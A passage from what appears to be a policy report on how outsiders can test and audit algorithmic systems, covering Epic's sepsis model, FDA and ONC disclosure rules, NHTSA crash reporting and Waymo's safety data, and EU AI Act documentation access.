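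The Michigan researchers worked for a user of the software, so they were not strictly external testers. A hospital has a reason to find out whether a tool works poorly, because its own staff have to answer the alerts. It also has reasons to keep quiet about a poor tool it has already paid for, and a hospital without a research department may never test the tool.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Andrew Wong, who led the first Michigan test, then tested the new version with researchers from other health systems. Their paper, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), covers 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems. The researchers set the threshold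 at each system so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score, then compared the other results.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Typical warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
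| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Cases caught if those left out count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Unlike its figures for the old version, Epic's figures for the new one (0.83 to 0.86 at three sites) are close to what the researchers found.

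The last two rows are less favorable to the model. It can't produce a reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count comes back, so on Epic's advice the researchers left out people who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, that was 30% of all sepsis cases. The last row counts them as missed, which lowers the share caught at Michigan from 60% to 42%. Many of these patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff would have noticed without the software, but hospitals should know that the 60% figure excludes them.

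Hospitals also can't reuse each other's thresholds. A score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to 37 at Emory, and a hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss far more cases than it expected. Even with the threshold adjusted for each site, the model would flag about one visit in five at Michigan and one in 20 at MetroHealth. Each hospital can train its own version of the model, so a test at one hospital evaluates software that the others do not have.

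The results change again with the unit of analysis. The AUCs in the table measure how often a patient who developed sepsis scored higher at some point during the visit than one who did not, but a nurse who sees an alert wants to know whether this patient is about to get worse. When each score is judged on whether it predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUC at Michigan falls from 0.82 to 0.75, and staff would have to check 69 high scores to find one case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but, as Wong and colleagues note, can't make them more accurate.

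The study's design may slightly favour the new model. Staff saw only the new model's alerts, while the old model ran in the background. The definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to do both can help make its own prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

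That definition creates a bigger problem for fairness. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated does not count as a case, so the test doesn't penalise the model for missing them. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the test will not show the disparity, just as the cost data did not show the full extent of illness in Black patients.

The researchers checked the model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Its performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, and they saw no major departures from that pattern. Performance that varies this way is still unequal, and a group for which the model works worse gets worse warnings whatever the reason. The audit reported AUCs and typical scores for each group, but not the share of sepsis cases the model missed. Some groups were very small. MetroHealth had only 30 Asian patients with sepsis, so if the model caught 60%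 of them, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 18 percentage points either side.

As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old one.

### Public summaries of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, such as programs that look for tumours in scans. Most AI devices go through a process called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA then posts a summary, which the company usually writes. Hospitals and outside researchers can read the summary but not the full test results that the company filed.

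Several teams have counted what these summaries contain. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, from April 2025, covered 903 devices. It found that the summaries reported a clinical performance study for 56% of the devices and stated that none had been done for another 24%. Of the devices with a study, 29% had data by sex and 23% had information on age groups.

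*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (September 2025) examined the summaries of 691 devices cleared by mid-2023. Of these summaries, 53% did not state the training sample size, 95.5% lacked study participants' demographics, and 91.3% had no bias assessment. Companies that assessed bias mostly looked at sex and age, and often left out race and skin tone. Skin tone matters for any device that shines light through the skin or photographs it.

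Reporting is somewhat better for newer devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices that the agency authorised in 2024. Data on race or ethnicity were reported for 15.5% of them. Complete figures for sensitivity (the share of people with the condition whom the device detects) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the device clears) were reported for fewer than a fifth. A buyer needs both figures, because a device that marks every scan as suspicious has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

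Only 16.7% of the 2024 devices had a reported predetermined change control plan, in which the company tells the FDA in advance how it will update the algorithm. Without one, a reader of the summary has less information for judging whether the test results still apply to the product.

The teams counted different things, so these percentages don't reliably show a trend. For example, a summary could give the sex of the test patients without reporting whether the device worked equally well for men and women. A company may also have run a test that its summary omits. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* acknowledges that companies may have sent the FDA information that the summaries leave out. The agency's reviewers may therefore know how a device performs on older women or Black patients, but a hospital that serves many such patients can't find out from the public record.

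The same gap exists in Japan. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined the package inserts of AI radiology products approved there, and none gave results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three gave results by make of scanner. One program for finding lung nodules detected 65% of them on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines, and false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across makes. A hospital can use figures like these because it knows which scanner it owns, and inserts could give results by age or sex in no more space.

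*The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (August 2026) argues that even regulatory summaries that report results for subgroups may not make clear who has to deal with any harm or how a patient can challenge a decision.

### Source attributes for tools in health records

Many of the prediction tools in hospital record systems fall outside the FDA's device review, so they have no public summary. Another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), tried to fill this gap through its certification of health-records software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In a 2021 survey cited in the Federal Register (2025), 96% of hospitals had certified software.

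ONC's HTI-1 rule of January 2024 required certified software with a predictive tool to provide 31 "source attributes", a kind of model card. These included who developed and paid for the tool, what it predicts, its intended and unsuitable uses, its training and test data, whether it uses demographic data such as race, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain it. Developers also had to assess and manage the tool's risks. They had until the end of 2024 to comply.

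The attributes were for users of the software, not the public. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to have access to a plain-language description on the screen, by clicking through to it, or through a link. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" Patients and external testers had no such right and would have needed a hospital to pass the information on.

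Source attributes might well have helped with the first problem in this section. A hospital that read "predicts future cost" under the tool's output could have asked whether cost was the right label for a programme meant for the sickest patients. Source attributes would have helped less with the sepsis tool, because the developer writes the entries and the Michigan test contradicted the developer's own accuracy figures.

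In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the requirement as part of a rule called HTI-5. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven.

The final rule came out in late October 2026 and is milder overall. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC removed 14 criteria, revised seven and kept 39 unchanged. But ONC still removed all the source attributes, along with the duties to keep them up to date and to manage the tools' risks. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the rule, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so as of early December the requirement is still in force for a few more weeks.

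Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post, summarises the arguments about the removal. ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital teams that choose, buy and monitor software, rather than doctors at the bedside.

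The commenters have the stronger argument. Even if few people read the model cards, someone at the hospital should read them before a tool is used. ONC's appeal to the discrimination rule is also awkward, because in 2024 it said the source attributes would help clinicians comply with that rule. Removing them leaves clinicians with the same duty and less information for meeting it. The savings of $1.55 billion cover all of HTI-5, so they do not show what the model cards cost.

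Some of the information may remain available. When ONC proposed dropping a different criterion, for lists of patients' implants, it argued that developers would not remove a feature their customers already used. Developers may likewise leave the existing screens in place. But somebody has to rewrite the entries each time a model changes, and after 28 December no certification rule will require developers to do so.

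Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large hospital system can probably insist on that. A small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may not know what to ask, like the cities that relied on a fact sheet when they bought software.

The same post describes WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Its vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records and found that Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors in the first three months. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. This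 doesn't prove the reviewers were right each time, but it shows how often they disagreed with the AI in real use. Neither FDA summaries nor source attributes had to include such a measure.

### Reporting guidelines

Medical researchers have written their own rules for describing prediction models. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024 by Collins and colleagues, is a checklist of 27 items to report in studies that develop or test a model. The items cover the source and dates of the data, who was eligible, and how the researchers defined the outcome, chose the sample size and handled missing data. They also cover performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, any steps taken to make the model fair, and whether others can get the data and code.

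The 29 STANDING Together recommendations cover health datasets, with some for the people who compile them and the rest for those who use them. People who compile a dataset should describe who is in it and who is missing, how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity, and where bias may have entered. Users should identify the groups at risk of harm, compare a model's performance across them, and report what they could not test.

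Together, the two documents cover most of what an outside reader needs to judge a published test. Neither has legal force. A journal can refuse a paper that ignores the checklist, and a funder or hospital can ask for it, but a company that publishes no study has nothing to submit. The documents also apply only to what researchers report, not to how well they did the work, so a study can meet every item even if one of its groups has only 30 patients.

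Wong and colleagues followed the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline in their paper on Epic's second sepsis model, so readers can see that the test left out 30% of Michigan's cases and work out how that affects the result. By contrast, the paper's source for Epic's own accuracy figures is a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company.

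## Crash reports from automated vehicles

A 2021 order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, requires companies that make or run automated cars in the United States to report crashes. Hospitals, by contrast, generally don't have to tell a regulator each time their software misses a case of sepsis. NHTSA publishes the crash reports as record-level data. But the order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars drive, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate crash rates.

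### What companies must report

The current version of the order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to manufacturers and operators that the agency names, and there were 106 of these in 2026. It covers automated driving systems and Level 2 systems. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least under some conditions, as in Waymo's driverless taxis. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises it throughout, as in the cars Tesla sells to the public.

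A company must report a crash if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out crashes in which the software handed control back to the driver just before impact. The duty starts when the company learns of a crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it hasn't verified the facts.

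| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Other crash with damage over $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
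| Smaller damage, if another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

A company that fails to report fully and truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions its developer designed it for), and the narrative, a free-text account of the crash. NHTSA states in its order that nothing else on the form can be confidential, because that kind of information is already public in police and government crash files.

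### The 2025 amendment and the 2026 review

Before June 2025, companies had to report every crash involving an automated driving system, however minor, and had one day to report the most serious ones. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, although the agency often didn't follow up for several days. The longer deadline that replaced it seems reasonable, and outside testers lose nothing from the change.

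Other changes reduced the data collected. Companies no longer report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle was towed but nobody went to hospital, no airbag deployed and no pedestrian or cyclist was hit. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this change and argued that the government should strengthen the programme. A crash that leaves a car undriveable is not trivial, and it is easier to identify than a crash with $1,000 of damage.

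The amendment also ended the monthly report in which a company confirmed that it had no new crashes or updates. A month without reports can now mean either that a company had no crashes or that it failed to report them. New York's hiring law has the same weakness, because there can be several reasons for an employer's silence.

NHTSA reviewed the order again in 2026, when it needed approval to collect the reports for three more years. It received 14 comments, most of them supportive but asking for changes. In May, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) announced that the order would not change. The agency refused to add fleet mileage because it considers the order an early-warning system for defects, not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparison. NHTSA, unlike the public, can still request a company's mileage during an investigation.

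The agency also objected to the burden on companies, which looks small for driverless fleets. NHTSA expects about 67 companies to report crashes of automated driving systems. If each spent two hours a month reporting its mileage by city, the total would be about 1,600 hours a year, adding about 8% to the 19,208 hours the agency estimates for the whole programme. Level 2 mileage would be harder to collect, because it depends on when millions of private owners switch the system on.

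NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which gives it another chance to require mileage reporting. The Office of Management and Budget also lists a planned NHTSA rule on assessing automated driving, including metrics to track safety outcomes. To track outcomes across companies, the agency would probably need to know how many miles each company's vehicles drive.

### Why counts can't rank companies

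Crash counts can be misleading when they aren't adjusted for miles driven. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

Comparisons between companies also have to account for where they drive. The two companies in the table below are invented, but the human injury-crash rates are those Waymo uses for Phoenix and San Francisco.

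| | Company A, Phoenix | Company B, San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes reported | 40 | 20 |
| Miles driven | 40 million | 10 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Human drivers' rate in the same city | 2.03 | 7.25 |
| Reduction compared with human drivers | 51% | 72% |

Company A, in Phoenix, has twice as many crashes as company B, in San Francisco, but half as many per mile. Company B still improves more on local human drivers, because human drivers have over three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. NHTSA's file would show only the number of crashes for each company.

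Differences in reporting add to the problem. Scraping a parked van triggers a report for a driverless taxi but not for a Level 2 car. Manufacturers whose cars transmit data after a crash also learn of more crashes than those that wait for customers to complain, so better monitoring can make a company look worse. NHTSA also found that, under earlier versions of the order, some companies had mislabelled Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa.

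Crash counts from before and after June 2025 aren't comparable, because the reporting threshold changed to exclude some minor crashes, which lowers the count without making any car safer. Many of the reported crashes are very minor. In 41% of Waymo's, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour.

### How many miles a comparison takes

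Even when mileage is known, deaths are too rare for most comparisons. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were safer than human drivers. They based this calculation on US averages for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes.

| | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
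|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles with no such event needed to show a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles needed to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row applies the rule of three. One death would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The last row is much higher because a tester has to distinguish two similar death counts. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would be involved in about 120 deaths and cars that are 20% safer in about 96. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover that distance.

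A larger improvement is much easier to detect. If automated cars cut deaths by 80%, about 580 million miles would usually be enough. Human drivers would be involved in about 6.3 deaths over that distance, so two or fewer deaths involving automated cars would be convincing evidence of a lower rate. Cars that are 80% safer would have two or fewer 87% of the time. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace its total could reach 580 million in about another year and a half. But RAND's death rate is a national average for all kinds of road, and a test on city streets would need a local rate.

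Testers therefore use milder crashes, which are frequent enough to count. This assumes that a system that avoids mild crashes also avoids fatal ones. The assumption is plausible but not guaranteed, since a car could be excellent at avoiding low-speed collisions at junctions but no better than a human at avoiding a head-on crash.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The most detailed published comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo itself. Its researchers set out the method in peer-reviewed papers, including one by Kusano and colleagues in 2025 that covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since applied the method to new data on its public safety hub website. The latest update, in September 2026, covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to the end of June. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than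 human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death.

The previous edition of the hub, which runs to March 2026 and covers 220.6 million miles, shows how these figures arise.

| | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.91 | 0.71 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.68 | 0.30 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
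| Serious injury or death | 0.23 | 0.01 | 94% | 83% to 99% |

These intervals are based on Waymo's counts of about 156, 66 and 3 crashes, and treat the human rates as exact. The last interval is wide because it depends on only three crashes. That count could rise, because Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Two more serious-injury crashes would cut the reduction from 94% to about 90%.

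The human rates come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day because the official mileage figures are yearly averages.

People also don't report every crash to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. The 32% is a national estimate, and under-reporting may differ between cities, but the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73% without the adjustment. Waymo doesn't adjust the figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those two comparisons slightly unfavourable to its cars.

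Another possible bias favours Waymo. Its cars often drive empty between passengers, while a car with a human driver always has at least one person inside who could be hurt. The airbag figures are less affected by this bias and show the same 82% reduction, so empty cars probably don't explain much of the result.

The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo cars had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 340 expected for human drivers. The difference was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, where Waymo cars had 73, compared with 139 expected. These counts ignore fault, so they include crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind. Waymo cars had 8 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with about 11 expected for human drivers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

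The benchmark for Waymo's cars is the average driver, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This is the right comparison for measuring how road safety changes when Waymo's cars replace typical driving, but it doesn't show whether they are safer than a sober taxi driver in a new car. Waymo argues that nobody publishes the crash and mileage data for taxi drivers needed to test that.

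Waymo also uses its rates to claim that at least 841 people avoided injury. This figure assumes that human drivers would otherwise have driven the same miles. If some passengers would have taken a train or stayed at home, or if the cars drive extra miles empty, the true number is lower.

### What outsiders can check

Waymo (2025) lists files that anyone can download. They contain miles by location, the human benchmarks and, for each crash, the federal report number and the outcomes it counts towards. An outsider can look up each crash in NHTSA's file, read what happened, decide whether Waymo has classified it correctly, and recalculate the rates and intervals. No other company in this report's cases has linked its results to a government file in this way.

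Outsiders can't check the mileage, because it comes from Waymo's own records and NHTSA doesn't collect it. But a moderate error would have little effect on the results. If the true mileage were a fifth lower than Waymo states, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 77%. Outsiders also lack the video and sensor recordings, and can't rule out unreported crashes. Waymo would find it hard to hide many injury crashes, though, because the other people involved can complain to the police, a lawyer or a journalist.

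Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car touched nothing, even if the car's braking may have caused two others to collide. Police data also leave out such vehicles, so the comparison is consistent. The exclusion still deserves scrutiny, because automated drivers might cause more of these crashes than human drivers do.

The results also combine data from years of software updates. The published mileage isn't divided by version, so many good miles from earlier versions could obscure a recent version's poor performance.

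A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an outside group funded by insurers, supports the main finding. IIHS compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human-driven miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). It counted crashes serious enough for a police report. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Based on about 64 Waymo crashes, the 95% interval for the 68% reduction is roughly 60% to 76%.

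Austin was the one city where Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate. Waymo opened its service there to the public only in March 2025, after the study period, so the Austin result is probably based on few miles. In Waymo's own later data, which cover almost 16 million miles in Austin, its injury-crash rate is 79% below the human rate.

The press described the study as independent, but Waymo's hub quotes the institute's research chief under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". A partnership need not involve money, and the study's result is less favorable to Waymo than the company's own, though the two cover different crashes. Any such study probably also relies on Waymo's mileage data. Hughes (2026) complains in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that data on automated vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human crashes.

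### Tesla and the confidential fields

Tesla runs a smaller robotaxi service than Waymo and has sold millions of cars with Level 2 software. It publishes overall figures for miles driven per collision, but outsiders can't link them to individual federal crash reports as they can with Waymo's figures. In 2025 it also claimed confidentiality for the written narratives in its robotaxi crash reports, so the public could see only the coded fields.

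The Washington Post sued to obtain withheld crash data. In 2025, Tesla argued in the case that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performed.

The coded fields alone can leave the cause of a crash unclear. If a robotaxi hit a fixed object at low speed and nobody was hurt, the software may have failed to detect a chain across a car park, or a remote operator may have steered the car into a fence. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four Tesla reports from mid-2026, one of which Tesla classified as a remote operator collision. A tester who counted that crash as a failure of the driving software could blame the wrong part of the system.

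The version field would help show whether an update had fixed a fault. The design-domain field would show whether a company lets its cars drive in conditions they weren't built for, such as heavy rain.

The trade-secret argument is strongest for the parts of a narrative that explain how sensors or software behaved, and weak for the events themselves, which took place on a public road in front of witnesses and sometimes police. The order already allows for this difference by requiring a company to bracket the specific words it considers confidential, and NHTSA tells companies to keep such claims narrow. Waymo competes directly with Tesla, yet its method relies on readable narratives to find injuries of unknown severity.

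A version name reveals almost nothing about how the software works. Tesla objects to disclosing it because outsiders could then count the crashes for each version. Tesla is right that such counts could mislead, since a version on a million cars will have more crashes than one on ten thousand. But the remedy is to publish the miles driven with each version as well, and Tesla has those figures.

However, a company may not need a trade secret to keep its information from being disclosed. The order cites a 2019 Supreme Court decision, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, under which commercial information can be exempt from disclosure without proof that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. It can be enough that the company keeps the information private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. NHTSA avoids this problem for most of the form by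 telling companies in advance that it gives no such assurance.

NHTSA receives the full reports, so it can investigate a crash even when the public version omits details. But it says the law bars it from sharing the confidential parts with anyone else, including state governments. Texas, where both Waymo and Tesla run robotaxis, therefore gets only the redacted version. When NHTSA writes the permanent regulation, it could remove the version and design-domain fields from the list of exceptions and require companies to publish at least the part of each narrative that describes what a bystander could have seen.

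## The EU AI Act's documentation and who may read it

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to record more about how they built and tested an AI decision system than any of the US rules described so far. Most of those records go only to public authorities. Researchers, journalists and campaign groups will see a much shorter version.

The Act became law in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools, credit-scoring tools and many medical devices. Those duties do not apply yet. For hiring tools, they start on 2 December 2027, after a delay the EU agreed to in July 2026.

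Suppose a Dutch company sells software that ranks job applications, and a Spanish supermarket chain uses it. The Act calls the Dutch company the provider and the supermarket chain the deployer. A market surveillance authority in each country enforces the rules.

### What the data must be like

*Article 10*, in the European Commission's online text of the amended Act, requires the provider's training, validation and testing data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible. They must also suit the place and setting in which employers will use the tool. If the Dutch company trained its model on applications for office jobs in Rotterdam, it has to consider whether the data fit people applying to stack shelves in Seville. It can combine several datasets to meet the requirement.

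The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. This matters for hiring tools because many are trained on recruiters' past choices, which are only a proxy for who would do the job well. The provider must also identify gaps in the data, such as the lack of information on how rejected applicants would have performed. It must examine the data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it. The article emphasizes systems whose outputs influence later inputs, as when this year's shortlist becomes next year's training data.

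Article 10 requires the provider to assess whether it has enough data, but sets no minimum sample size, fairness measure or threshold. A test dataset could therefore match the makeup of the applicant pool exactly and still include too few people from a minority to reveal a gap between groups.

### The technical file and the instructions

Before it sells the tool, the provider must write a technical file, which it then has to keep up to date. The European Commission's *Article 11* names the intended readers as national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that governments approve to assess products. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the file must contain, including:

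- the software version and how it relates to earlier ones
- what the system optimises for, and the main design choices
- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them
- the test data, the measures of accuracy and of potentially discriminatory impacts, and signed and dated test reports
- the accuracy for particular groups of people
- the plan for monitoring the system after sale

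A good file would contain most of the information an outside reader should ask for about a test. Annex IV does not explicitly require it to state the decision threshold, the number of people in each group or confidence intervals, although the test reports may include them.

Smaller companies can provide these elements in a simplified form, using a template from the Commission. The 2026 amendments extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business. Many hiring vendors are probably small enough to qualify, and they may not have to document results by group if the template drops that requirement.

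The supermarket gets the instructions for use instead of the technical file. The instructions must state the tool's purpose, its expected accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. But the European Commission's *Article 13* requires results for particular groups, and information about the training and test data, only "when appropriate". Results by group seem appropriate for a hiring tool, but the provider decides first whether to include them. An employer that wants the test reports has to negotiate for them, as do the US cities that buy software based on a fact sheet.

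### Who checks the file

No outsider has to check a hiring tool's technical file before the tool goes on sale. Most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, go through "internal control", according to *Article 43* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. Under *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, from the same copy, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical file, then signs a declaration that the tool complies.

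Some other systems need an outside assessment. A provider of face recognition software must use a notified body unless it has applied the EU's technical standards in full, and many medical devices already undergo outside assessment under separate rules. The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the notified body to examine the quality system and the technical file. It can also obtain the training and test data and, if other checks are not enough, the trained model. That is far more access than ProPublica or the Michigan researchers had. But the provider chooses and pays the notified body, which makes it a paid auditor rather than an external tester.

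Once a hiring tool is on the market, the market surveillance authority can demand the technical file, the datasets and, as a last resort, the source code. The Commission's AI Office takes over this role if the same company or group made both the tool and the general-purpose model it runs on, or if the tool is part of a very large online platform. The AI Office can inspect premises, copy records and appoint independent experts. It must also publish its decisions on breaches and name the company.

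Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights read the documentation. One example is a national equality body investigating complaints from older applicants. Under the amended version, these bodies request the documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. The authority must act "without undue delay", but has no fixed deadline. Bodies that can demand documents directly under other laws keep that power. If the documents do not resolve the complaints, the equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test of the tool. This is the closest the Act comes to external testing of a hiring tool, because neither public body works for the provider or the employer.

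The table shows who can see each document for the Dutch company's tool. The company itself holds all of them.

| Document | Supermarket | Market authority | Equality body | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | No right | On request | Unclear | No |
| Technical file | No right | On request | Through the market authority | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the database |
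| Declaration of conformity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the database |

### The public entry beside the technical file

The provider must register the tool in an EU database before selling it. A recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya says the database should be free, searchable and machine-readable. Such a database would be a considerable improvement on the arrangement in New York City, where researchers spent hundreds of hours searching employers' websites for audits.

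The entry gives the provider's name, the tool's purpose, the countries where it is on sale, and a "basic and concise" description of its inputs and logic, according to the European Commission's *Annex VIII*. For hiring tools, the entry also includes the instructions for use, so any accuracy figure in them becomes public, though the figures used to calculate it may not.

| What a tester wants to know | Public entry | Technical file |
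|---|---|---|
| Where the training data came from | Only if the provider thinks it appropriate | Yes, with selection and labelling methods |
| Overall accuracy | Yes, with the measure used | Yes, with test reports |
| Results by group | Only if the provider thinks it appropriate | Yes, for accuracy; other measures depend on the tests |
| Counts of right and wrong decisions | Not required | Probably, in the test reports |
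| Individual records | No | Not required |

To see how much this difference can matter, suppose the Dutch company tests its tool on 2,000 applicants, and experts judge which of them are qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,200 | 800 |
| Qualified, shortlisted | 390 | 230 |
| Qualified, rejected | 90 | 90 |
| Not qualified, shortlisted | 90 | 30 |
| Not qualified, rejected | 630 | 450 |

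The company could truthfully write in its instructions that the tool is 85% accurate for both men and women. A tester with only the public entry could not calculate anything more. With the counts, the tester would find that the tool rejects 28% of qualified women and 19% of qualified men. Overall, it selects 32.5% of women and 40% of men, an impact ratio of 0.81 with a 95% interval from about 0.72 to 0.92. The tool just passes the US four-fifths rule, but the sample is too small to rule out a ratio below 0.8.

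Even with the technical file, a tester could not regroup the applicants by age or check the experts' judgements, because both would require individual records. Registration also does not give anyone the right to send test applications through the tool.

The database also leaves out most users. *Article 49* of the AI Act requires public authorities to register their use of a high-risk system and include summaries of their assessments of its effects on fundamental rights and data protection. Private employers can register voluntarily. A researcher could find out that a city council uses the Dutch tool, but probably not that the supermarket does. The supermarket will have to tell applicants that it uses the tool but, unlike employers in New York City, it does not have to publish selection rates.

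The Act handles exemptions better than New York's law. If a provider decides that its tool falls within a listed use but poses no significant risk, it must still register the tool and state which exemption applies. A tool that profiles people cannot use these exemptions, so software that ranks applicants would seldom qualify. The 2026 amendments weakened the registration requirement by removing the summary of the provider's reasons from the entry. The provider must still document its reasoning for the authorities, but outsiders will see only which exemption it claimed.

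Police and migration systems are registered in a non-public section of the EU database, with less information. If a European police force used software like the British search tool, outsiders could not look up its entry, let alone its error rates.

### Bias testing and sensitive data

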